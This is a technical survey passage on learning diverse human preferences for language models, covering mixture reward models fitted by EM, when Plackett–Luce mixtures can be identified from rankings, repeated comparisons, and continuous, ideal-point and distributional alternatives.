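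The EM-DPO experiments with Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, used five EM iterations. In one experiment, 1,500 simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, and computing time grows at least that fast, so EM-DPO needs much more memory and computing time than adding small heads to a fixed reward model.

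### How fits go wrong

A mixture's likelihood usually has several peaks, and EM climbs towards a nearby one. Nguyen and Zhang note that it converges to a stationary point, which may not be close to the best solution. That point may not even be a peak. If all the components start out identical, their responsibilities always equal their mixing weights, so they all train on the same weighted data and stay identical. EM-DPO begins with copies of a single language model, so it needs something to separate them. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by K-means, a clustering algorithm, and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the starting point.

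The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reuses Chakraborty and colleagues' hard-assignment algorithm and starts each component near the single model's estimate, with random noise added. To choose a starting point, Nguyen and Zhang's method turns each ranking into a list of zeros and ones that record which item came first in each pair. It then compresses these lists, groups them with K-means, and estimates initial rewards from the share of wins in each cluster. In their simulations, this gave consistently better starting points than random ones, and running EM afterwards improved the estimates further.

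A mixture's components have no particular order, so the definition of recovery in *MoPLEx* allows for swapped labels. Interchangeable labels cause a separate problem when someone averages parameters across posterior samples or repeated runs. Suppose the components have weights of 2 and −1, and half the samples list them in the opposite order. Averaging by position gives both components a weight of 0.5, which makes the mixture equivalent to a single model. One can match the components before averaging, as for the weight error, or average the predictions instead, as Myers and colleagues do when they calculate log-likelihood.

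A component can also lose nearly all its data. *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (2025) reports that an overwhelming number of the poor solutions met in practice involve at least one collapsed cluster that has lost its members to stronger clusters. It proposes detecting the collapse during the EM loop and restarting that cluster from a modified combination of the best models found so far. Components of a mixture reward model can collapse in the same way. A component with a small mixing weight gets low responsibility even for annotators it fits well, as in the example where the responsibility was 0.32. With less data, its fit may get worse, which lowers its responsibilities again. *MiCRo*'s penalty and the leak in leaky EM are meant to prevent this collapse.

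A mixture can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a component that doesn't represent a distinct preference. Many of *MiCRo*'s ten heads for RPR appear to duplicate one another. The table sorts them by their accuracy on four of the nine attributes.

| Heads | Clarity | Scientific rigor | Linguistic creativity | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six similar heads | 0.09–0.38 | 0.08–0.23 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.70–0.96 |
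| Three similar heads | 0.91–1.00 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.13–0.28 | 0.29–0.39 |
| One other head | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The ten heads seem to cover about three kinds of preference. *MiCRo* treats extra heads as fairly harmless because they tend to get low weights, but finds that more heads make the router harder to train. It suggests removing heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

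A spare component may also fit noise. Suppose a main component with a mixing weight of 0.95 gives each of an annotator's three answers a probability of 0.1, while a spare component gives every answer a probability of 0.5. The spare component's responsibility for that annotator is 0.87. This can usefully keep careless answers from distorting the main component's rewards. But the annotator may instead belong to a minority with the opposite preferences, for whom the mixture has no component yet. A component that gave each of the three answers a probability of 0.9 would fit them almost six times as well as the spare component. A designer should therefore check that a component predicts new answers from its annotators better than chance, and that it reappears when the fit starts from a different point, before treating it as a group of people.

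## Can the groups be recovered from comparisons at all?

A component that reappears from a new starting point is unlikely to be an accident of the fit, but a quite different mixture may fit the data equally well. If two mixtures give every possible answer the same probability, no amount of data can distinguish them. A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameters do this, so that unlimited data of the given kind would determine the parameters. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, apply this definition to mixtures, counting those that differ only in the order of their components as the same. They show that whether a mixture model is identifiable depends on the number of components and on how many options people rank at a time.

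### Different populations, same answers

Li and colleagues give an example with four responses, A, B, C and D, and two populations that each consist of two equal groups.

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Suppose people see only A, C and D. In both populations, half of them rank the responses A, C, D and the other half rank them A, D, C. The two populations also give the same results for the other three triples and for every pair. They differ only in which preferences go together. People who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in population 1, but they prefer D to C in population 2. No set of three responses contains both of these pairs, so only a ranking of all four shows the difference.

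This example depends on people never making mistakes. If they followed a Plackett–Luce model with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 down each list, A would beat C 88% of the time in population 1 and 84% in population 2, so enough pairwise comparisons alone would distinguish the populations. But some other mixtures with finite rewards remain indistinguishable. The construction in Zhao and colleagues' proof gives the following pair of mixtures, in which people rank three options and each group has its own probabilities of ranking each option first.

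| | Group's share | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixture 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both mixtures put A first with probability 0.52, second with probability 0.29 and last with probability 0.19. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six rankings is as likely under one mixture as under the other. Yet both groups in mixture 1 like A best, while a fifth of the people in mixture 2 like A least. A designer therefore cannot learn from any number of these rankings whether a minority likes A least.

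### How long the rankings have to be

The recipe makes all the options except one equally good. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of that one option, so with $m$ options each component is described by $m$ numbers, one for each position. If there are $2k$ candidate components and $2k$ is greater than $m$, their lists of numbers are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of the lists is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures with identical predictions. The example above has four candidates and three positions. Zhao and colleagues prove that the terms can always split evenly, with $k$ components on each side. Recovery of $k$ components can therefore fail whenever $m\le 2k-1$.

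They also have two positive results. A mixture of two components is always identifiable from rankings of four or more options. With six or more options, a mixture of $k$ components is identifiable for almost all parameters if

$$k\le\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the parameter space, just as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper.

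| Options ranked | Some mixtures are unrecoverable with | Proven to work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 or more components | No mixtures |
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more | 2 components, always |
| 6 | 4 or more | 2 components, always |
| 8 | 5 or more | 2 always, up to 6 almost always |
| 10 | 6 or more | 2 always, up to 24 almost always |

The theorems do not cover three components with six options. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that recovery always works in this case, but Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, still list the always-identifiable case as an open question for three or more components.

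All these results assume unlimited data. A mixture very close to an exception is identifiable in theory, but distinguishing it from another mixture with nearly the same ranking probabilities may take an impractical number of rankings.

Zhao and colleagues apply their results to an earlier analysis that fitted four components to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the components as voting blocs. The negative theorem applies to four components when there are fewer than eight options, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues do not show that such a set exists, but they think anyone who interprets the blocs should argue that the blocs are unique.

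### Why Myers and colleagues used rankings of six

Myers and colleagues cite the factorial bound as a reason for asking people to rank six trajectories when there are two components. Six is the shortest ranking that the bound covers, and it allows exactly two components. Rankings of four would have satisfied the stricter theorem about two components, but they also chose six because it provides more information per query. The original theorem assumes that people rank every option. Myers and colleagues extend it to a robot that has hundreds of trajectories and shows only six at a time.

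Myers and colleagues also tested five components with rankings of six options. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires eight options for five components, and some mixtures of five can't be recovered with fewer than ten. But in the theorems, each option has a separate score in each component, while Myers and colleagues compute all the rewards from a short list of features. In the moon lander task, five components have a total of 40 reward weights and four free mixing weights, and these 44 numbers have to fit the rankings of every possible set of six from 1,000 trajectories.

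This restriction probably makes up for the short rankings. Zhao and colleagues' unrecoverable mixtures need five of the six options to tie exactly in every component. With varied features, a component can hardly produce such ties in query after query unless it assigns nearly everything the same reward. A theorem from economics shows that with linear rewards, even choices among three options can be enough for recovery, but it requires features that vary continuously, and a fixed set of 1,000 trajectories does not meet that condition. Recovery of five components is therefore likely in this setting but not proven.

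Myers and colleagues worry that rankings may take people too long when there are many components. The required ranking length grows slowly because the factorial grows quickly (ten options cover 24 components), but ranking ten robot movements is already a lot to ask.

### A test with synthetic groups

Li and colleagues used artificial data with two, three or four groups to test how ranking length affects group recovery. Each response was a list of integers, one for each group, and each group ranked responses by its own integer. They trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, by expectation–maximization on rankings of two to eight responses, and measured how often the model assigned new rankings to the right group.

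The model could not fully recover even two groups from pairwise comparisons. With three or four groups, it did little better than random guessing, even with up to 100,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose with longer rankings, and the model recovered the groups once each ranking had more than twice as many items as there were groups.

Part of that rise comes from the extra information a longer ranking gives about the person who made it, not from identifiability. Even someone who knew each group's rule often couldn't tell which of two groups a person belonged to, because both groups would give the same answer. The table shows the best accuracy possible for someone who knows the rules, assuming the groups are equally common and the integers are unrelated.

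| Groups | Random guessing | Best possible from pairs | Best possible from rankings of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 84% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 78% |

With three or four groups, the trained model's accuracy on pairs was close to the value in the random-guessing column and well below the value in the next column. So the short answers don't fully explain the result, and the training did fail to find the groups.

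### Adding generated responses to the bottom

Li and colleagues propose to lengthen short rankings without asking people anything more. MoPLEx, their method, generates additional responses with the base language model and places them, unranked, below all the responses that the annotator ranked. If $m$ responses have a ranking and the total is now $m'$, component $c$ gives the longer list the probability

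$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{e^{r_c(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m}e^{r_c(y_l)}+\sum_{j=m+1}^{m'}e^{r_c(y_j)}},$$

where $y_t$ is the response in position $t$. The second sum in the denominator contains the generated responses, which compete for every position and always lose.

This assumes that every group would rank every generated response last. Li and colleagues checked the assumption on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked language-model responses, using reward models trained for each of its criteria. More than 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation, but wrong for up to a fifth of the generated responses.

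They also prove that the longer lists make a mixture of $k$ components identifiable if at least $k$ generated responses have distinct scores in every component. Zhao and Xia show that without distinct scores, lists that rank only the top $m$ options can fail to identify $k$ components when $k\ge(m+2)/2$, no matter how many unranked options follow.

A more serious problem is that the theorem covers data in which any of the $m'$ responses might reach the top. With two original responses and 24 generated ones, the top two places can be filled in 650 ways. MoPLEx's data contain only two of them, because the method itself puts the generated responses last.

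Adding generated responses to the bottom of every ranking gives no information about which group an annotator belongs to. Suppose people in Li and colleagues' two example populations rank three responses at a time, and the designer adds ten generated responses below them. The two populations gave the same answers before the addition, so their data are still the same afterwards, and any algorithm has to return the same groups for both. The longer rankings can lead the algorithm to select one mixture over another, but only because of the designer's assumption. The added responses may still help training in other ways, for instance by teaching every component that generated text is usually worse.

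### Choosing among three

Comparisons between two responses can fail to reveal groups with opposite preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population with linear rewards in which half the people have weights $\beta$ and the other half have weights $-\beta$. For any pair, the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response add up to 1, so the population splits 50:50. The data are therefore the same for every $\beta$, including zero, which would mean that nobody has a preference.

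Unequal groups have the same problem. If 60% of people have weights $\beta$ and 40% have the opposite weights, and $\sigma$ is the first group's probability of choosing a response, the population's probability is

$$0.6\,\sigma+0.4\,(1-\sigma)=0.4+0.2\,\sigma=0.2\,\sigma+0.8\times\tfrac12.$$

The last expression describes a population in which 20% of people have weights $\beta$ and 80% flip a coin. Single pairwise answers therefore cannot be used to distinguish a large minority with opposite tastes from careless annotators. In effect, they show only how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite. If no two groups have opposite weights, nothing cancels, and even pairwise answers can be enough to recover the groups when rewards are linear and the features vary enough.

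Adding a third response can distinguish populations that look the same in pairwise comparisons. Suppose one response has a feature value of 1 and two others have 0. In one population, everyone is indifferent to the feature. In another, half the people give it a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. When people compare the first response with just one of the others, 50% choose it in both populations. When they choose among all three, 33% of the first population choose it, compared with 43% of the second, which is the average of 79% in one group and 6% in the other.

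Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in economics in 2012. One choice per person, from at least three options, is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in an unlimited population. The theorem makes four other assumptions:

- Rewards are linear in known features.
- The features of each option can take any value in some region around zero.
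- People's weights are unrelated to the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages and higher moments to determine it.

Identifying the groups depends heavily on the assumption about features. Zhao and Xia instead give every option a free score in each group, and then choices among up to three options cannot always identify two groups, but choices among two, three and four options can. These choices show how many people rank one option first and another second, without anyone giving a ranking. Anyone who would choose B from B, C and D either also chooses B when A is available, or ranks A first and B second. The share who choose B from B, C and D, minus the share who choose B from all four, is therefore the share who rank A first and B second. These shares, together with the pairwise choices, are enough to identify the two groups.

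The linear theorem applies only loosely to language models. A designer cannot set the features of a written response to arbitrary values, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

They did test three-way choices on a difficult artificial case. They scored 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", on five personality traits and simulated users with three personalities. Two were exact opposites, and each user made only one choice. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted its choices.

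| Training | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Unrelated personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO with three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personality labels, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The improvement occurs on the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, though some of it may come from the extra information in a choice among three. The results remain far below those with true labels, so identifiable groups can still be hard to find with a limited number of answers.

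### Linking answers to people

Another solution is to record who gave each answer. In Li and colleagues' example, it is enough to ask each person to choose between A and B and between C and D. In population 1, the people who choose A also choose C, while in population 2 they choose D. Answers to one question alone give no information about the groups, but each person's pair of answers distinguishes the two populations.

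Chidambaram and colleagues note that one person's weights can be identified from that person's answers alone, given enough varied pairwise questions. The person has to answer at least as many questions as there are weights, which is unrealistic for a large reward model. Grouping similar people reduces the number of questions each person has to answer, because everyone in a group contributes to the same estimate.

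*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) shows how to recover the groups when each user compares only some of the pairs. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two users of the same type may have no question in common. Wu and colleagues therefore represent each user by a list of 100 numbers, each of which is one item's wins minus its losses in that user's comparisons. If one user prefers A to B and another prefers A to C, they have answered different questions, but both answers raise A's number.

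These net-win lists keep the types about as far apart as the full comparison lists do. They also reduce the noise by a factor of about 10, the square root of the number of items. The algorithm clusters the users by their lists and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster.

If there are about as many items as users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows with the square of the number of types, times logarithmic factors. With that many comparisons, the algorithm puts at most a fraction $1/\log n$ of each type's users in the wrong cluster, where $n$ is the number of users. This is about 11% when $n$ is 10,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that the error misplaced users add to a cluster's estimated scores is at most proportional to their share of the cluster, so a few of them have little effect.

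The theorem assumes types of equal size and randomly drawn scores. Its growth rates are useful but its constants are not, since taken literally they would require about 800,000 comparisons from each of 10,000 users to separate two types. Still, it shows that pairwise questions are enough if each person answers several of them, so the problem with pairs is largely not knowing which answers came from the same person.

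### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question to the same person serves a different purpose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a single comparison can reveal about the reasons for disagreement. They code a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and define three quantities for each question:

- The average preference $\mu$ is the mean answer across the population.
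- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of people's own average answers. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if the population splits evenly into two halves that never waver.
- The non-binary share $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would have been "neither" or "I can't say" if the form had allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only $\mu$. A 50:50 split might come from people who are each drawn to both options, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues show that, for a given $\mu$, $\alpha$ can take any value up to $1-|\mu|$, and $\tau$ any value up to $1-\alpha-\mu^2$. If 70% choose the first option, $\mu$ is 0.4, and $\tau$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

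Two answers from the same person to the same question, $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, settle the value of $\tau$:

$$\tau=\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big]-\mu^2.$$

This is because, once a person's tendency is fixed, the two answers are independent and have the same mean. The average of their product is therefore the average squared tendency, and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves the variance of the tendency.

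Suppose people in the 70:30 population give the same answer both times in 90% of cases. The product is then 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.8, so $\tau$ is 0.8 − 0.16, or 0.64. Two different people disagree 42% of the time, while the same person gives different answers 10% of the time. The gap is 0.32, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that it always equals $\tau/2$. If all the disagreement were noise, the two rates would be equal and $\tau$ would be zero.

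Repeats cannot reveal $\alpha$, which requires a form that lets people decline to choose. The independence assumption may also fail, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is. Precise estimates also need a lot of data. The paper's conservative bound calls for about 15,000 repeated pairs for a single question, plus some 61,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 that allow people to decline, to be 95% sure whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie above or below given thresholds when both are at least 0.1 away.

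Asking people the same question again does not recover the groups, even if their answers never change. In Li and colleagues' example, everyone answers consistently, so $\tau$ is 1 for A against B and for C against D in both populations. Repeats show that the disagreement on each question is real, but only answers to different questions from the same person show which preferences go together. A designer with a limited budget who wants to fit a mixture should therefore ask each annotator many different questions and repeat only a few as a check.

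Asking each person the same question repeatedly does help recover the average reward, which anonymous comparisons cannot reveal. In the earlier example of a quarter with a strong preference and a majority with a mild one, the answers split 50:50 although the first option led by 0.64 on average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, recover such averages by asking each person the same question $d$ times. If the first option wins $W$ times, they estimate that person's difference in reward as $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, and average over people. In the example, the expected estimate is zero with one or two answers per person, 0.02 with three and 0.20 with ten, and it approaches 0.64 as the number of answers grows.

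The sign is therefore correct from three answers onward in this case, but close contests need more. Aiyer and Shao prove that the required number of repeats grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest gap in average reward, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. A simpler method, which limits each person's maximum-likelihood estimate to the possible range and then averages the results, needs a number of repeats that grows with one over the square of the gap. Most platforms collect fewer repeats than either method needs. In January 2024, LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

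## How many groups are there, and what if people do not fall into groups?

The theorems on recovering groups assume the number of components is known, but designers rarely know it. Myers and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest fitting the mixture with several numbers of components and comparing the results.

### Choosing the number of components

Designers can choose the number of groups by comparing log-likelihood on held-out data, which falls when an extra component has learned noise. The likelihood of the training data is not enough, because an extra component never makes the best fit worse. The component can always take a mixing weight of zero, which leaves the old fit unchanged. Holding out some of each person's answers tests predictions for people in the training data, while holding out all of some people's answers tests predictions for new people. The best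 number of groups can differ between the two tests.

Information criteria avoid the need for held-out data by charging for every parameter. The best known is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=p\ln n-2\ln L,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the maximum likelihood. The model with the lowest BIC wins. In the moon lander task, each extra component adds eight reward weights and one mixing weight. With 15 rankings, the log-likelihood therefore has to rise by more than 9 × ln 15 / 2, or 12.2, to justify another component. With 1,000 rankings it has to rise by 31, which is only 0.03 per ranking. The more data there are, the smaller the improvement that BIC accepts as a new component.

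BIC has other problems with mixtures. Its derivation assumes that the data determine every parameter, but if a spare component has a weight of zero, the data don't constrain its rewards. It is also unclear whether to count people or answers as observations when each person answers several times. Greene and Hensher's road study had 274 drivers and 4,384 choices, so the penalty per parameter is 5.6 if we count drivers and 8.4 if we count choices.

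Counting parameters does not work for language models. One linear head on the 3-billion-parameter model that *MiCRo* uses has about 3,000 weights. With RPR's 5,800 training comparisons, each head would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 13,000 to justify its weights under BIC. Going from coin flips to perfect predictions on all the data raises it by only about 4,000, so BIC would rule out even a single reward model.

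Bayesian nonparametric methods put a prior on the grouping and let the number of groups grow. Under the most common such prior, the Dirichlet process, a new person joins an existing group of $n_k$ people with probability $n_k/(n+c)$ and starts a new group with probability $c/(n+c)$, where $n$ is the number of people so far. Fitting the model updates these probabilities using the data. The designer chooses $c$ instead of the number of groups. With $c=1$, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 5 for 100 people and 10 for 10,000, so the number of groups the method finds depends partly on the prior and the sample size.

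### What happens when the number is wrong

Myers and colleagues fitted models with one, three, five and seven components to rankings from five simulated experts. The models with five and seven components had the highest log-likelihood, but only the one-component model was significantly worse. The method can therefore still fit quite well with the wrong number of components. However, the test gives little support to the suggestion that trying several numbers could reveal the true number, because it did not clearly separate three, five and seven.

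The test questions may be part of the reason. The log-likelihood is an average over random queries, and 1,000 of the 1,110 trajectories in this simulation had nearly the same features. About half of all random queries contain only these similar trajectories. Two of these trajectories typically differ in reward by about 0.25, so even someone who knew an expert's weights exactly could predict the choice only 56% of the time. Quite different mixtures would get similar scores on these queries.

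*MiCRo* measured the accuracy of the best head for each attribute. On RPR, models with one or five heads were less accurate than larger ones, and accuracy then leveled off. This measure favors large mixtures because they have more heads to choose from. Still, five heads were surprisingly too few, given that the ten heads seem to cover only about three kinds of preference. Extra heads may help during training because each starts from a different point, making it more likely that at least one learns each kind.

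Li and colleagues found no significant gain in clustering or ranking accuracy beyond 12 components on the Persona data, which come from 12 demographic profiles. Clustering accuracy was almost certain not to improve, because a thirteenth component has no profile to match and any answer assigned to it counts as a mistake. The ranking result is better evidence that 12 components are enough, but the test set has only 258 comparisons, or about 21 per profile, so a small gain would be hard to detect. Each component makes the language model about 3.4% larger.

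In these tests, using too few components hurt predictions more than using too many. A designer who only wants good predictions can therefore err on the high side, as long as there is enough memory to hold the components and enough labeled data to choose between them.

### Why a good fit does not show that the groups exist

A population with no groups can produce exactly the data that a mixture predicts. Suppose people answer a series of questions by choosing between a long response and a short one, and differ only in the weight they give to length. In one population, the weights follow a standard normal distribution, so most people care little about length and a few care a lot. In another, half the people have a weight of 0.89 and the other half −0.89. Both populations split 50:50 on every question. The table shows how likely someone is to choose the long response after choosing it every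 time so far.

| Earlier choices, all for the long response | Normal distribution | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

With up to three answers per person, the two populations give identical data, so a mixture of two components fits the first population perfectly. With four answers per person, it would still take thousands of people to tell the populations apart. More varied questions make this easier. For example, if the gap in length doubles, people who answer twice give the same answer 70% of the time in the first population and 75% in the second.

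The difference matters most for people who answer often. After one person makes ten identical choices, the normal model estimates that this person cares about length more than most, while the two-group model can only assign them to the first group.

Components can also represent criteria rather than people. HelpSteer2's training comparisons come from ratings on five criteria, so *MiCRo*'s five heads for that dataset describe criteria, if they describe anything. They behave more like two heads than five. Three are 81% to 83% accurate on helpfulness and 83% to 85% on verbosity, while the other two are 64% to 66% accurate on helpfulness and 92% to 93% on verbosity.

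### Mixed logit

In the mixed logit model from economics, each person's weights $w$ come from a distribution $f$ over the population, which can be continuous. The probability of a person's answers $x_1,\dots,x_J$ is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_J)=\int \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(x_j\mid w)\,f(w)\,dw,$$

where $P(x_j\mid w)$ is the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce probability. The integral rarely has a formula, so software draws many values of $w$ at random and averages.

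McFadden and Train prove that a mixed logit can approximate, as closely as one likes, any model in which people choose the option with the highest random utility. The theorem allows any distribution $f$, but in practice the analyst has to choose one. A normal distribution is convenient, but its tails can imply implausible preferences. If the weight on cost has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model implies that 16% of people would rather pay more. With Greene and Hensher's latent classes, the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution.

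*An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete Versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity* (Andrews, Ainslie and Currim, 2002) compared the two approaches on simulated household purchases. The continuous models fitted the data better, but both kinds predicted held-out choices about equally well, except that the continuous models did very poorly for households with few purchases. These results can differ from the table above because the models in the study had to estimate the distribution, whereas the table treats it as known. Preference data for language models are often similarly sparse, since many users give only two or three answers.

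### A learned vector for each user

A mixed logit needs a short list of features. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, let a neural network learn how people differ. Each user has a hidden vector $z$, and the reward depends on both the response and the vector:

$$P(s_A\succ s_B\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(s_A,z)-r(s_B,z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

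A second network, the encoder, takes several of the user's labeled comparisons and outputs the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The two networks train together, so the encoder learns to put into $z$ whatever helps predict the user's other answers.

Poddar and colleagues found that this gave more accurate rewards on language data from diverse users. They also trained a single policy that takes $z$ as an input. For a new user, the system infers $z$ from a few comparisons, and the policy adapts without further training. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach and contrasts it with the simpler one of describing the user in the prompt.

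Poddar and colleagues point out that the method needs several answers from each user. With a single answer, $z$ should remain very uncertain. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a version that sets $\Sigma$ to zero during evaluation, which makes the predictions repeatable but gives an estimate from one answer the same certainty as an estimate from twenty. The coordinates of $z$ are also hard to interpret, whereas a designer can inspect what each component of a mixture prefers.

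### Ideal points

An ideal-point model gives each person a favorite position in the space of responses, and the person prefers whatever is closer to it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build each user's ideal point $a_i$ from $K$ prototypes $p_k$:

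$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad d_i(y)=\lVert f(y)-f(a_i)\rVert^2.$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and $f$ is a learned map. User $i$ is more likely to prefer the response with the smaller distance $d_i$.

Suppose the only feature is length, $f$ leaves it unchanged, and the prototypes are at 100 and 500 words. A user who weights the prototypes equally has an ideal length of 300 words. A mixture with one component at each prototype would instead predict that this user wants 100 words half the time and 500 words the other half. A reward that is linear in length cannot express an ideal of 300 words, because it always favors either the longest response or the shortest.

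PAL has to estimate only $K$ weights for a new user, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that it can adapt to new users from a few examples. But it can only represent people whose preferences lie between the prototypes, so it can't represent someone who wants 800 words if every prototype is for a shorter length.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, calculated how much people save by sharing part of an ideal-point model. Each user $k$ has an ideal point $u_k$, and everyone measures the distance to an item with features $x$ in the same way:

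$$\lVert x-u_k\rVert_M^2=(x-u_k)^{\top}M(x-u_k).$$

The matrix $M$ determines how much each feature counts and how features interact. With $d$ features, it has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries, and each ideal point has $d$. For 10 features, there are 55 shared unknowns and 10 more for each user. One user alone would have to answer 65 questions, but 55 users who share $M$ would have to answer only 11 each. These counts assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two distances. Ordinary comparisons reveal only which item is closer, so people would have to answer more of them, but sharing $M$ still reduces the number each person must answer.

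### Shared traits

Groups can share structure too. Fitting a separate reward model to each group leaves small groups with little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, assume that the designer knows which group each annotator belongs to, and write group $u$'s reward weights as

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u,$$

where the columns of $B$ are $K$ traits learned from everybody's answers, and $w_u$ contains the group's nonnegative weights on them, which add up to 1. With 100 groups, 768 features and 5 traits, there are about 4,200 numbers to estimate instead of 76,800.

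They compared the method with separate reward models, using each approach to train a language model to serve the worst-off group. For film reviews, the simulated majority wanted short text and the minority wanted positive, fairly short text. For math problems, the majority mostly valued brevity and the minority valued step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Math, separate | Math, shared |
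|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, and on the math task it did worse than a separate model once the minority reached 15%. But the math results are noisy. The separate model's score drops from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%, even though more data should help. The reported margins of error, about 0.003, are far too small to explain this drop, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

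It is also unclear why sharing helped. The experiments had 2 groups, with 2 traits for the reviews and 16 for the math problems. With at least as many traits as groups, $B$ can store each group's weights in a separate column. The formula then doesn't restrict the groups' weights, and with fixed features the maximum-likelihood estimates would be the same as those of separate models. The gains must come from something else, perhaps from the way training adjusts the shared layer. Sharing saves parameters only when there are fewer traits than groups.

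### A distribution of scores for each response

All the models so far give each person or group a reward function. Another family gives each response a whole distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning after showing that a single model follows the Borda count. In its simplest form, each response $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is the chance that a random score for $a$ exceeds one for $b$:

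$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s_a$ warns that people may be judging $a$ by different standards. A cautious system can then choose a response whose low scores are still acceptable, even if another has a higher average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the method recovers the true distribution of people's rewards. Comparisons of two responses are not enough on their own, because doubling both standard deviations and the gap between the means leaves the prediction unchanged.

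A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot show that a response scores either very high or very low. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues remove this restriction. Their model turns random noise into a score in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters. The average of these scores did better than a conventional model trained on the same data, at 66.2 against 62.3 over six benchmark scores.

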